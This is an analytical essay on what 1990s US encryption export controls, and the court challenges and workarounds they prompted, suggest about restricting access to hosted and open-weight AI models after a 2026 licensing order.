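# Lessons from Encryption Export Controls for Restricting Access to AI Models

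## What is an export when the thing exported is software, knowledge or a service?

An export control is a legal rule that requires government permission before listed goods, software or knowledge go to foreign countries or persons. Does using such a rule to restrict access to an AI model by nationality or location slow the spread of the model's capabilities, and how much does it harm users at home? The question became practical on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of them, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, counts 18 days before the public could use Fable 5 again.

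The nearest precedent for restricting access to AI models is encryption, which scrambles information so that only someone with the key can read it. The United States tightly restricted encryption exports for decades, greatly loosened the rules in 2000, and still controls some encryption products. Encryption programs and AI models both have civilian and military uses, and people abroad can use either without a physical shipment.

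### How an export control works

Most American controls on such dual-use items are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. The regulations start from the Commerce Control List. According to BIS's *Definitions of Terms*, the list has ten categories, each with five lettered groups: equipment, testing and production gear, materials, software, and technology. Encryption software has the code 5D002, where the 5 stands for telecommunications and information security and the D for software. Know-how about encryption counts as technology, so its code has an E in place of the D.

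Whether a company needs a licence to export a listed item depends on where the item is going and who will receive it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* gives the example of a single piece of technical information. A company might need no licence to give it to a Canadian in Canada, might need one to give it to a South African in the United States, and might have no lawful way to give it to a Russian in Russia. BIS can license individual exports or publish a licence exception, which is a standing permission for anyone who meets the stated conditions. It can also require a licence for particular exports, whether or not the item is listed, by sending a company an "is-informed" letter. The order to Anthropic was a letter of this kind.

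The penalty falls on the exporter, the person in the United States with the authority to decide on and control the sending. The Miami Herald reported that the Commerce Department threatened Anthropic with "prompt criminal and civil penalties" in a letter. Civil liability is strict, so a company can be penalized for a violation it didn't intend, which gives it a reason to refuse customers it has doubts about.

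Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, in the text current in August 2026, the EAR do not cover technology or software that is available to the public without limits on redistribution, or the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. Encryption source code is outside the EAR when printed in a book, but the same code on a disk is covered unless it is publicly available and meets further criteria.

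### Four things a government can try to control

Export controls have applied longest to physical goods, such as telephones that scramble calls or chips for training AI models. A government can also control copies of a program, or the technical knowledge needed to make or repair something. The use of a service is harder to classify, because the customer receives only the results of work done on somebody else's computer, and not a machine, a program or technical knowledge.

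BIS defines an item as "commodities, software, and technology". Software means programs fixed in some tangible medium. Technology, which has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech, is the information necessary for the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of an item. A laser is a commodity, and the knowledge of how to build one is technology, whether an engineer writes it down, says it aloud or lets a visitor work it out by looking.

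Services have no such entry. In 2008 a company asked about cloud computing, which means renting out computing power over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) answered that the EAR do not cover the provision of computing capacity, because the provider ships no commodity, software or technology to the user, and that the provider does not need to ask customers their nationality. BIS later considered programs that customers run on an American server instead of downloading them, including encryption products that some foreign government agencies would have needed a licence to download. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concluded that if those agencies used the products on a server in the United States, "there is no export of software", although there might be an export of technology.

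These opinions have limits. Manuals and advice on how to use the rented capacity count as technology unless they are public. An American who knows that a service will directly help make chemical or biological weapons anywhere, or missiles in certain countries, needs a licence for the service itself. Treasury sanctions can require a separate licence. Many in Congress still thought the gap needed a statute. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let BIS regulate "remote access" to controlled items as well as their export, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports.

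### Export, release and the foreign person

The current definitions date largely from a rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) issued to bring its terms closer to those in the State Department's arms regulations. The table gives a shortened version of each definition and a made-up example.

| Term | Meaning in the EAR | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Sending or taking an item out of the United States in any manner; the term also includes deemed exports | A firm in Boston emails a controlled program to Berlin |
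| Reexport | Sending an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another, or releasing technology or source code abroad to a national of a third country | The Berlin office forwards the program to Seoul |
| Release | Letting a foreign person inspect an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or exchanging technology or source code with a foreign person in speech or writing | An engineer walks a foreign colleague through the source code |
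| Deemed export | Releasing or otherwise transferring technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States | The colleague is an Indian citizen on a work visa in Texas, so the release counts as an export to India |
| Foreign person | Anyone who is not a US citizen, a permanent resident or a protected individual such as a refugee; also foreign governments, international bodies, and organisations neither incorporated in the United States nor organised to do business there | The Indian engineer, until she becomes a permanent resident |

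Unlike an ordinary export, a deemed export doesn't require anything to cross a border. It depends on who receives the information, so a conversation with an Indian citizen in a Texas laboratory can be an export to India. BIS goes by the recipient's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so it treats someone born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen as Canadian.

An inspection also has to reveal something to count as a release, so a visitor who walks past a controlled machine has normally received nothing. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that when BIS adopted the definition in 2016, it explained that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that the mere possibility of access to technology is not a release.

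### Operating a finished program

The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code, "but not object code". Source code is the text that programmers write and read. A program called a compiler turns it into object code, which a computer can run but almost nobody can read. Most people who use software on their own computers have only the object code.

So the engineer in Texas can run a controlled program in its finished form, as object code, without her employer making a deemed export. Her employer may need a licence to show her the source code. If she flies home with the finished program on her laptop, that is an ordinary export. The distinction is sensible because someone who reads the source code learns how to make another program, rather than just what this one does. It is imperfect, since a patient specialist can reconstruct source code from object code, but BIS still left object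 code out of the deemed export rule.

The rule therefore leaves out operation. This omission is small for many products, because the secret worth protecting is how they are made, but it is larger when operating the product gives a rival what it wants. For example, someone who can query a model that is good at finding software flaws can learn those flaws without knowing how the model works.

BIS controls the use of software in a few cases. It classifies a software key, the code a customer enters to unlock a program, the same way as the program and requires the same authorisation. An account on an AI service also lets its holder use software, but the comparison is incomplete because the holder gets no copy. Encryption software also has its own definition of export, which covers both source code and object code. Under this definition, putting a program on a website that people outside the United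 States can reach is an export unless whoever posts it takes precautions, such as checking the internet addresses of those who download it. Inside the United States, the definition covers only transfers to an embassy or affiliate of a foreign country, so an American can show encryption source code to a foreign colleague there without exporting it.

### Keys and weights

An encryption program combines a message with a key, which is a long number, to produce text that looks random. A symmetric system uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt the message, while an asymmetric system uses two mathematically related keys, one for each task. The method can be public because secrecy depends on the key. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each added bit doubles the work for an attacker who has no better method than trying them all. Forty bits allow about 1.1 trillion keys, and 56 bits allow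 65,536 times as many. Users generate their own keys, and the program's developer has no further role.

The EAR now contain a rule that depends on this property. A company that sends controlled but unclassified technology abroad in encrypted form has not exported it if the data stay encrypted all the way from sender to recipient, the encryption meets a federal standard or an equivalent, and the company does not deliberately store the data in certain listed countries. If the company knows that handing over the key will give someone unauthorised access to the technology, it needs the same permission for the key as it would for the technology. For this purpose, BIS considers who can read the data and gives little weight to where the data are.

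Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and a large model has billions of them. The weights and the model's architecture, which specifies how the numbers combine, together make up the working model. Someone who has the weights and suitable computers can run the model without its maker's permission, remove its safeguards, or study it to build a competitor. In January 2025 BIS created a list entry, 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced models. The E in the code classified them as technology rather than software. BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule behind the entry, but references to it were still in the regulations in August 2026.

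Companies offer models in two ways. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights and anyone may download and run them. A hosted model stays on servers that its provider chooses. The user types a request, the servers compute a reply, and the user receives only that reply, not the weights, the architecture or the source code.

### A copy and a service

An open-weight model poses much the same problem for export controls as an encryption program did in the 1990s. Once a copy is abroad, it keeps working indefinitely, its owner can duplicate it at almost no cost, and neither the maker nor the maker's government can recall it. A control on copies therefore has to succeed before the first one leaves the country, or at least before many do.

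The provider of a hosted model can switch it off. From users' perspective, Anthropic did this worldwide within the evening. Officials who controlled encryption exports in the 1990s had no comparable power over a program already in foreign hands. The provider can also cut off a single customer, or restore the service when the government reverses its decision, as the Commerce Department did at the end of June 2026.

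But users keep the answers they have already received after the service ends, and some of those answers may themselves be controlled technology. Researchers at the Law Reform Institute, who wrote the Just Security article, asked public models from four leading American developers plain questions about weapons systems, without using tricks to get round the models' safeguards. Each model produced information that would probably count as controlled under the State Department's arms rules in at least one category of weapon. The researchers did not build anything to check whether the information was right, so the test shows that models will produce such material but not how useful it is.

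In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a second model on the answers, which transfers part of the first model's ability without transferring its weights. Anthropic has said repeatedly that foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, have systematically queried its models for this purpose. Knowledge of how to build a model also spreads without anyone using the model, through published papers, which the EAR exempt, and through researchers who change employers or countries.

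Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asks whether the thing exported is the weights, the act of computing a reply, or the capability itself. The choice affects what a control can achieve. If the weights are the export, a hosted model has not left the country, and keeping it on the provider's servers already achieves most of what a border control would. If the capability is the export, some of it leaves with every useful reply, and cutting off access withholds only what the user still needs from later replies.

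## How did the United States control encryption exports, and why did it relax the controls?

For most of the second half of the twentieth century, American export law classed encryption as a weapon. The government put it on the United States Munitions List in 1954, when armies, diplomats and spies were almost its only users, and anyone who wanted to send it abroad needed a licence from the State Department. Forty years later, alongside tanks, body armour and radar, the list covered equipment and software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information", as District Judge Richey (1996) quoted it in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*. That wording applied to programs for encrypting a small business's e-mail as well as to military scramblers.

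Munitions controls suited encryption less well from the 1970s, as civilian use grew. In 1975 the government published the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher with a 56-bit key, and banks began using it to protect money transfers. The State Department reviewed civilian exports case by case. A company unsure whether its product was a munition could ask for a ruling. If it was, the company applied for a licence, and officials considered the product, the buyer and the destination. Exporters had little recourse, because in 1989 Congress barred the courts from reviewing decisions to designate items as munitions.

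Case-by-case licensing can work for equipment with a few dozen buyers, but not for software that sells thousands of copies in shops. In 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes foreign communications, agreed on a faster process with a trade group, the Software Publishers Association. A mass-market program could move to the Commerce Department's looser rules after a review of 7 or 15 days if it used one of two approved ciphers with a key of no more than 40 bits. Companies had no comparable way to sell software as strong as DES to the foreign public.

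### What the agencies expected to lose

The NSA can read an intercepted message only if the sender did not encrypt it, or encrypted it badly. William Crowell, the agency's deputy director, told the court in the Karn case that interception was essential to national defence and foreign affairs. He argued that if encryption products spread, foreign intelligence targets could more easily keep vital information from the United States.

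Law enforcement also worried about criminals using encryption. In *Encryption Export Policy* (1996), a White House memorandum to his cabinet, President Clinton wrote that encryption used by international criminal organisations could threaten Americans at home as well as abroad. Commerce officials named terrorists and drug smugglers in *Encryption*, a chapter of the department's 1999 report on its foreign policy controls.

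Outsiders could not check how large the loss would be. On 15 November 1996, Clinton determined in Executive Order 13026 that encryption exports could do harm "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" from foreign suppliers. He added that officials could not discuss the facts about foreign availability in public or in court without revealing classified information. Commerce normally has to consider foreign availability when it controls an item, but the order made this optional for encryption.

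The 1999 chapter replied publicly to the companies that complained. A 1995 joint study by Commerce and the NSA had found that claims of widespread foreign availability were inaccurate, and officials still thought American encryption was better on the whole. But they conceded that few customers, if any, test the quality of encryption before they buy, and that some foreign makers used the American controls in their advertising. If buyers go by price, features and advertised strength, they may choose foreign products even when American ones are better engineered.

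### Longer keys in exchange for key recovery

By 1996 the administration wanted to let companies export stronger encryption while keeping the government able to read what people encrypted with it. Its solution was key recovery, in which the maker of an encryption product arranges for an approved agent to hold the user's key, or other information that unlocks the data. The encrypted output carries a label that identifies the agent. An official with legal authority can then get the key from the agent and read the message "without the cooperation or knowledge of the user", according to the rule that Commerce published in the Federal Register (1996) on 30 December.

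Under that rule, companies could export products with key recovery at any key length after a single review, provided that Commerce accepted the key recovery agent. This did not apply to exports to Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria, which the US government accused of supporting terrorism. For two years from 1 January 1997, a manufacturer could also export products without key recovery, with keys of up to 56 bits, if it filed a satisfactory plan for developing or selling products with key recovery. The permission lasted six months at a time, and renewal depended on meeting the plan's milestones. Commerce estimated that a plan would take 40 hours to write and each progress report eight hours.

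This was an unusual use of export law. Americans could use encryption of any strength at home, and no statute let the administration order manufacturers to build in key recovery. But because the administration controlled export licences, it could offer manufacturers access to foreign customers in return for adding key recovery.

### The transfer to the Commerce Department

Executive Order 13026 and the memorandum also moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Control List. Products designed or adapted for military use stayed on the Munitions List. Commerce officials expected the change to help sales, since some civilian buyers abroad preferred to avoid products that the United States classified as munitions.

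But Clinton kept many of the old restrictions. Exports to every country except Canada still needed a licence unless one of the concessions applied. The 40-bit shortcut for mass-market software remained, but encryption did not qualify for the general exemption for publicly available software or the exemption for foreign products with only a small share of American parts. The Justice Department gained a role in reviewing licence applications.

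Many exporters found the new regime worse than the old one. *Encryption Items* (1998), a later rule from the Bureau of Export Administration (the Commerce office that became BIS), summarises comments from 45 companies, groups and individuals. More agencies now reviewed each application, and for some destinations the exporter had to obtain a certificate from the buyer. To add a country to a licence that already covered thirty, a company had to submit a new application, whereas the State Department had accepted a letter.

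The Commerce Department rarely denied applications to export encryption. According to the *Encryption* chapter, it received 1,753 in fiscal year 1998. It approved 1,575, worth about $2 billion, and denied 13, worth about $2 million. It returned the other 165, worth about $378 million, without a decision. These figures understate the controls' effect because they leave out products that companies weakened to qualify for an easier export route and sales that companies never tried to make.

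Clinton also directed Commerce to treat encryption source code as a product rather than as technology. He reasoned that a computer can mechanically convert source code into a working program, so the government controlled the code for its "functional capacity" and not for any information it might convey. The EAR's rule on posting encryption code online comes from the same directive. Printed code stayed exempt, although officials reserved the option of controlling pages that a scanner could read.

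### The relaxation of 1998 to 2000

While the key-recovery plans were in effect, the Commerce Department began making exceptions for particular buyers. In May 1997 it announced that banks could supply customers worldwide with home-banking software with keys of any length. The table lists the wider concessions that followed. "The seven" are the countries named above.

| In force from | What exporters could send without an individual licence | To whom | Main conditions |
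|---|---|---|---|
| 22 September 1998 | Any key length | Banks and other financial institutions in 45 listed countries | One review of the product; financial communications only |
| 31 December 1998 | Finished products up to 56 bits | Users outside the seven | One review; no key-recovery plan |
| 31 December 1998 | Any key length | Subsidiaries of American companies outside the seven; insurers, health users and online merchants in listed countries | One review; stated uses only |
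| 14 January 2000 | Any key length | Private users outside the seven; governments too, if the product was a retail one | One review; reports on some exports |
| 14 January 2000 | Publicly available source code of any key length | The public, through an open website | Notice to Commerce of the web address, or a copy of the code |
| 19 October 2000 | Any key length | Governments and private users in the European Union and eight other countries | No 30-day wait |

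The 1998 concessions depended on who the customer was and how they would use the product. A bank in a listed country could buy encryption of any strength to communicate with its customers, but the customers could not use it to communicate with each other. Under the Commerce Department's December rule (Federal Register, 1998), an online merchant could take orders with strong encryption but could not use it for general messaging. Hospitals qualified, but foreign military health services and foreign drug manufacturers did not. Officials relaxed controls first where trade most needed encryption and where they presumably expected to learn the least from eavesdropping. In *New Encryption Regs Fail To Change Debate*, a statement for the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, Alan Davidson (1998) welcomed the 56-bit change but called the relief limited.

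The same rule abolished the key-recovery plans and the requirement to name a recovery agent. The special permission for products with key recovery remained, but manufacturers had less reason to use it as Commerce relaxed controls on products without key recovery.

The major change came with the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), which implemented a policy the White House had announced on 16 September 1999. A company could now ship a product of any key length to most private customers 30 days after submitting it for technical review, unless officials told it otherwise. Products classified as retail could also go to foreign governments. That classification depended on factors such as the product's functions, its sales volume, how the company distributed it and how much support the buyer needed.

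### Karn, Bernstein and Junger

Three Americans challenged the controls in court. All three cases were about source code, and in each one the government changed the rules before the case ended.

Philip Karn, a software engineer, asked the State Department in February 1994 whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier with source code printed in its fifth part. The department answered that the book was outside its jurisdiction. Karn then asked about a diskette holding the same code, and the department classed it as a defence article. He lost two appeals within the department and sued in September 1995.

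Richey ruled for the government in March 1996. He held that Congress had barred him from reviewing the designation itself. He assumed without deciding that the First Amendment protected the code, but upheld the control because the government was targeting what the code could do, not the ideas in it. Karn objected that foreigners could already get the same code from the book or the internet. Richey called this a disagreement with the President's foreign policy, which he said courts should not examine. He also found it rational to treat the disk and the book differently, since Karn conceded that encrypting with the printed code took more time and effort.

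Karn appealed, but the transfer to Commerce took place before the appeals court ruled. In January 1997 the court sent the case back so that the district court could consider the new rules, according to Karn's history of the litigation, *The Applied Cryptography Case*. Two years later a new judge let him seek evidence from the government and granted him a hearing, as Karn (1999) reported in *Good news in my crypto case*, a message to a mailing list. The rules of January 2000 allowed Karn to export the code freely, and he let the court dismiss the case as moot. "For all practical purposes I got everything I wanted," he wrote in *The Applied Cryptography Case*, although no appeals court had ruled on his constitutional claims.

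Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, sued in 1995 so that he could publish a paper on an encryption system he had designed, along with its source code. On 9 December 1996, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel held that the licensing requirement was an unlawful prior restraint, a rule that requires people to get official permission before they speak. Three weeks later the Commerce Department took over the controls. Bernstein amended his complaint, and in August 1997 Patel found the Commerce rules unconstitutional too, partly because they treated encryption differently from other software. She ordered the department not to enforce them against him, but a stay kept the order from taking effect during the government's appeal (Barnes Richardson, *Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals Finds That the Export Administration Regulations*).

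In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld Patel's ruling by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that the rules made scientists obtain a licence before publishing, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate procedural safeguards. Her opinion is famous as the ruling that made computer code protected speech, but it has no force as precedent because Chief Judge Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, withdrew it on 30 September 1999 and ordered a rehearing before a larger panel.

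The larger panel never decided the case, because the January 2000 rules changed what was in dispute. Bernstein then challenged the remaining restrictions. According to a Bernstein press release circulated in *DOJ says Bernstein encryption case is moot, should be dismissed* (McCullagh, 2002), the government told the court in October 2002 that it would not enforce several of them. Patel dismissed the suit a year later. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) quotes her as saying that Bernstein could return to court if he faced a "concrete threat of enforcement".

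Peter Junger, who taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, wanted to post his own encryption programs on his website. He also worried, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*, that the rules might keep him from admitting foreign students to his class. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of his five programs were subject to export controls. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence, but not an electronic version if it contained the controlled code. The district court rejected his challenge to the rules, ruling that source code is too functional to count as protected speech.

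The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision on 4 April 2000. In *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley*, Chief Judge Martin (2000) held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. He added that national security can outweigh that protection, but the government would have to show that the harm was real and that the rule would reduce it directly and materially. The record did not settle whether the government could show this, and he returned the case to the district court to consider the amended rules. *Junger* was still the leading decision on the subject when Patel dismissed Bernstein's suit in 2003.

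These cases are well known but set little binding precedent. The Sixth Circuit's holding concerns source code and binds the federal courts in only four states. Neither it nor Richey's judgment decides whether a company has a constitutional right to sell finished encryption products abroad. Patel held the licensing of source code unconstitutional, but no appeals court decision to that effect still stands, and the Supreme Court never took up the question.

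### Why the government gave way

Popular accounts often credit the Bernstein lawsuit with the relaxation, and for source code the dates fit. The White House announced its new policy four months after the Ninth Circuit panel ruled against the government, and the January 2000 rule gave people who publish source code nearly everything the three plaintiffs wanted. Officials said this part of the rule was a response to open-source software development, but they also had a motive to avoid a second defeat before a larger panel. A report on the Information Security News mailing list noted that Bernstein's lawyers complained that the government kept changing the rules to derail his case.

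Litigation does not explain the rest of the relaxation. Commerce eased controls on encryption exports to foreign banks eight months before the panel's ruling, without a court order. The Sixth Circuit ruled nearly three months after the January 2000 rule took effect.

Commercial pressure better fits the order in which the government relaxed the controls. Banks were the first buyers to get strong encryption, followed by insurers, hospitals and online shops, none of which could do business over the internet without it. In 1996, Clinton cited the economic importance of the encryption market as a reason for the transfer.

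The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Updates Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1998) listed the competitiveness of American business as an aim of the changes. Industry groups had contributed to that year's policy. Congress added a little pressure. Members introduced several encryption bills in 1997 and 1998, but none reached a floor vote in either house.

The role of foreign competition is harder to judge, because officials denied in early 1999 that it seriously threatened American firms but acted differently a year later. Companies had warned that the European Union might let encryption move freely among its members and some other countries. In the January 2000 rule, Commerce promised that American exporters would not be at a disadvantage if that happened. In October, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items*, a final rule with the same title as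 the January one, removed the waiting period and the special treatment of government buyers for exports to the EU, Australia, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Poland and Switzerland. In this case, the prospect of losing sales to European competitors seems to have directly changed American policy.

The security agencies may also have found the 2000 policy acceptable because it kept the controls that were probably most useful to them. It still required a technical review before sale, reports after some exports, and a licence for many sales to foreign governments. The review showed officials how a product worked before foreigners started using it, and foreign governments are among the NSA's most important targets. Officials said the policy still protected national security, but their statements don't reveal whether the NSA had found other ways to get what it needed or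 had lost the argument inside the administration.

Commercial pressure therefore explains most of the relaxation, and the lawsuits probably explain why the government treated source code generously. The controls that the government kept reflect the agencies' interests most clearly.

### What remained controlled after 2000

Exports to the seven countries and their nationals remained restricted. American suppliers still needed a licence to export anything other than retail products to governments outside the countries that the October rule favoured. An internet provider abroad could use any American encryption product to serve the general public, but the supplier needed a licence if the provider was going to run a private network for a government agency. Most new commercial products still needed review, and encryption designed for military use stayed on the Munitions List.

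The United States also kept its controls on know-how, but with a large exception that let American firms share encryption technology with their foreign subsidiaries, and with their foreign employees in the United States, without a prior review. A separate rule from 1996 had required Americans to get a licence before helping foreigners develop or manufacture controlled encryption abroad. In 2000, Commerce exempted people who worked with public source code from this rule. It removed the rule altogether with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption Simplification* (2008), on the ground that the ordinary controls on technology already covered such help.

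## Did the controls slow the spread of strong encryption?

The export controls did little to keep strong encryption from foreigners who looked for it, but they probably kept it out of some ordinary software for several years. Availability, inclusion by default and use are separate outcomes. Strong encryption is available in a country if someone there can buy, download or write it. A browser, mail program or telephone includes it by default if the owner doesn't have to do anything to turn it on. Use is the number of messages people actually encrypt. In the 1990s, critics of the controls mostly cited availability and defenders mostly cited low use, so both sides' evidence could be correct.

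### How PGP left the country

Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote the e-mail encryption program Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) and gave it away in 1991 so that the public would have it before Congress could outlaw such programs. Its keys were far longer than the export rules allowed, and it soon spread over the internet. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated for more than a year, then dropped the case without explanation (Diffie and Landau, *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, 2000). Nobody seems to have recorded how every version left the United States, but according to the user guide *pgp-faq*, one international edition came from source code that someone had exported illegally "at some point".

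Printing the source code was a slower but legally safer way to spread it. In 1995 MIT Press published all of it as a book, in a typeface that scanners could read easily. Zimmermann (1995), in *Author's preface to the book*, admitted that the book was mostly "boring source code" and gave civil liberties as the reason for printing it. MIT Press had asked the State Department to rule on whether it could export the book, but the foreword warned that the department had not cleared it.

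Foreign booksellers stocked the book anyway. In *new source of PGP sourcecode* (1995), Hortmann, a mathematician at the University of Bremen, described rebuilding PGP 2.6.1 by scanning a copy of the book, which he said people could buy in any bookshop. He wrote that the international distributors didn't seem to take any notice of the warning.

After the rules of December 1996 exempted printed code, Zimmermann's company, Pretty Good Privacy, Inc., used the same method deliberately and cited the exemption in its licence for PGP 5.0. *The History of Code is Free Speech*, an insider's account by hoffmang9, credits the plan partly to the company's lawyer, who advised that a ban on selling books would violate the First Amendment. The company printed the code in 12 volumes, with more than 6,000 pages, and shipped them abroad. More than 70 people across Europe worked for over 1,000 hours to turn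 the pages back into a program, according to a project page quoted by the blog Financial Cryptography (2008). If the 1,000 hours are a total, that is about half a year's work for one person.

Muffett argues in *The PGPi scanning project* that without the project, people around the world would not have the access to strong encryption they have today. This probably overstates the project's importance, since foreigners already had earlier versions of PGP. The scanning gave them a newer version they could use without relying on an illegal export, which presumably mattered more to companies than to private users.

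### Downloads for Americans only

American distributors could put strong encryption on the internet if they kept foreigners from downloading it. According to FindLaw's *United States Export Controls And The Internet*, the State Department's informal position was that a site had to refuse connections from abroad, or at least block them from accessing the encryption software. The department left distributors to work out how to do this.

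MIT offered PGP only to American citizens in the United States and Canadian citizens in Canada. Jeffrey Schiller, who ran the download site in his spare time, explained the procedure in January 1996 in *Re: Why can't I get PGP from MIT* (Schiller, 1996). Visitors answered questions about export law and licensing. The site then looked up the name of the visitor's computer and accepted it if it ended in .edu, .com, .mil, .gov, .us or .ca. Anyone with a different ending, including every .net and .org address, had to ask for an exception. Schiller complained that about 20 people a day did so. One of them had been trying to connect through a provider in New Jersey.

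The procedure excluded Americans whose addresses didn't qualify, and it could admit foreigners with .com addresses, because a company in any country can register a .com name. It also checked citizenship only by asking. Visitors to *Encryption Software Access*, the download page for a communications program called Kermit, likewise had to state where they were and whether they were citizens or permanent residents. According to a notice on the page, the rules applied even to software that was already easy to get abroad.

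Netscape, whose Navigator was a leading web browser, collected more information. To download the American version, which had 128-bit keys, in July 1996, a user had to give a name, postal address, e-mail address and telephone number, which Netscape stored in case law enforcement asked for them. Peter Junger, the law professor who later sued over the controls, mistakenly gave a New York area code with a Cleveland address, and the site rejected his details. Green (1996), in *Re: "address verification databases"?*, replied that Junger didn't need to use the site, because foreign servers already had copies of the American version.

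Distributors could not be sure that their checks satisfied the law. Weinstein (1996), a Netscape engineer, reported in *Re: Netscape download requirements* that the State Department told Netscape it had let MIT and others distribute software under an "old policy" and had not finished the new one, so Netscape's own permission was temporary. But Junger (1996) replied in the same discussion that an NSA employee on loan to the department's licensing office had denied that the office had either approved or disapproved MIT's system.

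Strong encryption was even easier to get in shops. In October 1996, Robichaux found the 128-bit Navigator on a CD inside a $49 computer book, with a small yellow "NOT FOR EXPORT" tag on the back cover (*Netscape does the right thing*, 1996). Checks like these could turn away a foreigner who answered honestly, but they couldn't stop an American who obtained a copy lawfully from passing it on, and one such person was enough to supply a server abroad.

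### The count of foreign products

People outside the United States also made their own encryption. The best-known attempt to measure how much is a George Washington University survey, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 10 June 1999). It counted 805 products from 35 countries. Britain made the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104.

The researchers updated a database that Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, had kept from 1993 until December 1997, when it listed 656 foreign products. To find more, they posted requests on mailing lists and newsgroups, read trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searched the web, which supplied most of the new entries. They counted any product that contained encryption, from chips and telephones to kits for programmers, whether or not it sold well.

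The total is therefore a better guide to the number of suppliers than to the number of people who had strong encryption. Hoffman and colleagues classed at least 167 of the products, about a fifth, as strong because they used one of five methods that allow keys longer than the 56 bits of DES. They did not report sales or numbers of users. Some of the increase since 1997 may also reflect better searching. Mexico, for example, went from one product to six because the team discovered a single company with five.

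The survey has weaker evidence about the quality of foreign products than about their number. Over the years the team had bought some foreign products and downloaded many others, and it concluded that they were on average comparable in quality to American ones. But the report describes no test procedure and gives no scores. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the research, and two of the five authors worked for Network Associates, which sold security software. These facts don't make the count wrong, but they are a reason to put less weight on the finding about quality.

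Three years earlier, a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, had been more sceptical of the same database. The council's *Export Controls* (1996) explains that Trusted Information Systems had brochures for more than 800 products but had obtained fewer than 10 percent of them. The committee found dangerous flaws just by reading brochures and manuals. One British product accepted a key of a single character, and an Israeli one came with a "super-password" from its maker. Such a product might be advertised as using DES but give its buyer very little secrecy.

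The committee did not think American products of the same kind were any safer. It cited a magazine reviewer with no special skill in encryption who had tested eight popular American programs. In less than two hours, he broke into files protected by four of them.

The survey may still have influenced policy. Hoffman's team presented its findings to Congress on the day of publication, three months before the White House announced that it would relax the controls. The university later wrote, in *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products*, that the work had "arguably" led to changes.

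### Encryption libraries outside the United States

An encryption library, or toolkit, is ready-made code that programmers can build into their own products, so it can protect more people than just those who install one finished program. By 1999 Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold two toolkits, C/SSL and J/SSL, that let programmers add SSL, the method browsers use to protect web traffic, with 128-bit keys. Entrust developed similar toolkits in Canada. Programmers in Australia had written a free library, SSLeay, that became the basis of the widely used OpenSSL.

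Foreign companies also sold software that added strong encryption to weakened American products. Baltimore's WebSecure sent a 40-bit export browser's traffic through a separate program that used 128-bit encryption. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, did something similar for internet banking, and by 1999 more than 100 financial companies used its main product. German banks could not get encryption that strong in a Netscape or Microsoft browser.

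American companies could support such work without exporting any encryption. The National Research Council listed several apparently legal ways to do so. For example, a company could sell a foreign partner the source code of a product without encryption, and the partner could then add encryption and sell the result. RSA Data Security, whose methods many American products used, announced a partnership to fund Chinese government scientists to develop new encryption software.

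Public source code made this easier, because foreigners could add what the American distributors had left out. Most American sites that offered Kerberos, a free system for verifying the identity of computer users, removed its encryption code and every instruction that called it. Diffie and Landau point out that a foreign programmer can restore such parts far more easily when the source code is public than when its maker keeps it secret.

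By the late 1990s, a foreign company with competent programmers could get good encryption without buying it from an American firm, but it still had to know that it needed encryption and take the trouble to add it.

### The case that the controls worked

The number of foreign products would matter less if the NSA's concern was encryption that people used without thinking about it. Diffie and Landau explain that interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record. If only a few messages are encrypted, they stand out and the equipment can record them all, but if many are encrypted, even weakly, they fill the interceptor's disks and make it hard to find the interesting ones. A few thousand PGP users therefore did the agency less harm than automatic encryption in every mail program would have.

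The controls were well suited to keeping companies from building strong encryption into their products. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, so it designed its products for export. It could have made a stronger version for Americans, but the two versions would have had to work together, and foreign customers would have known they were getting the weaker one. Adding encryption later was a poor substitute, since security works best when engineers design it along with the rest of the product.

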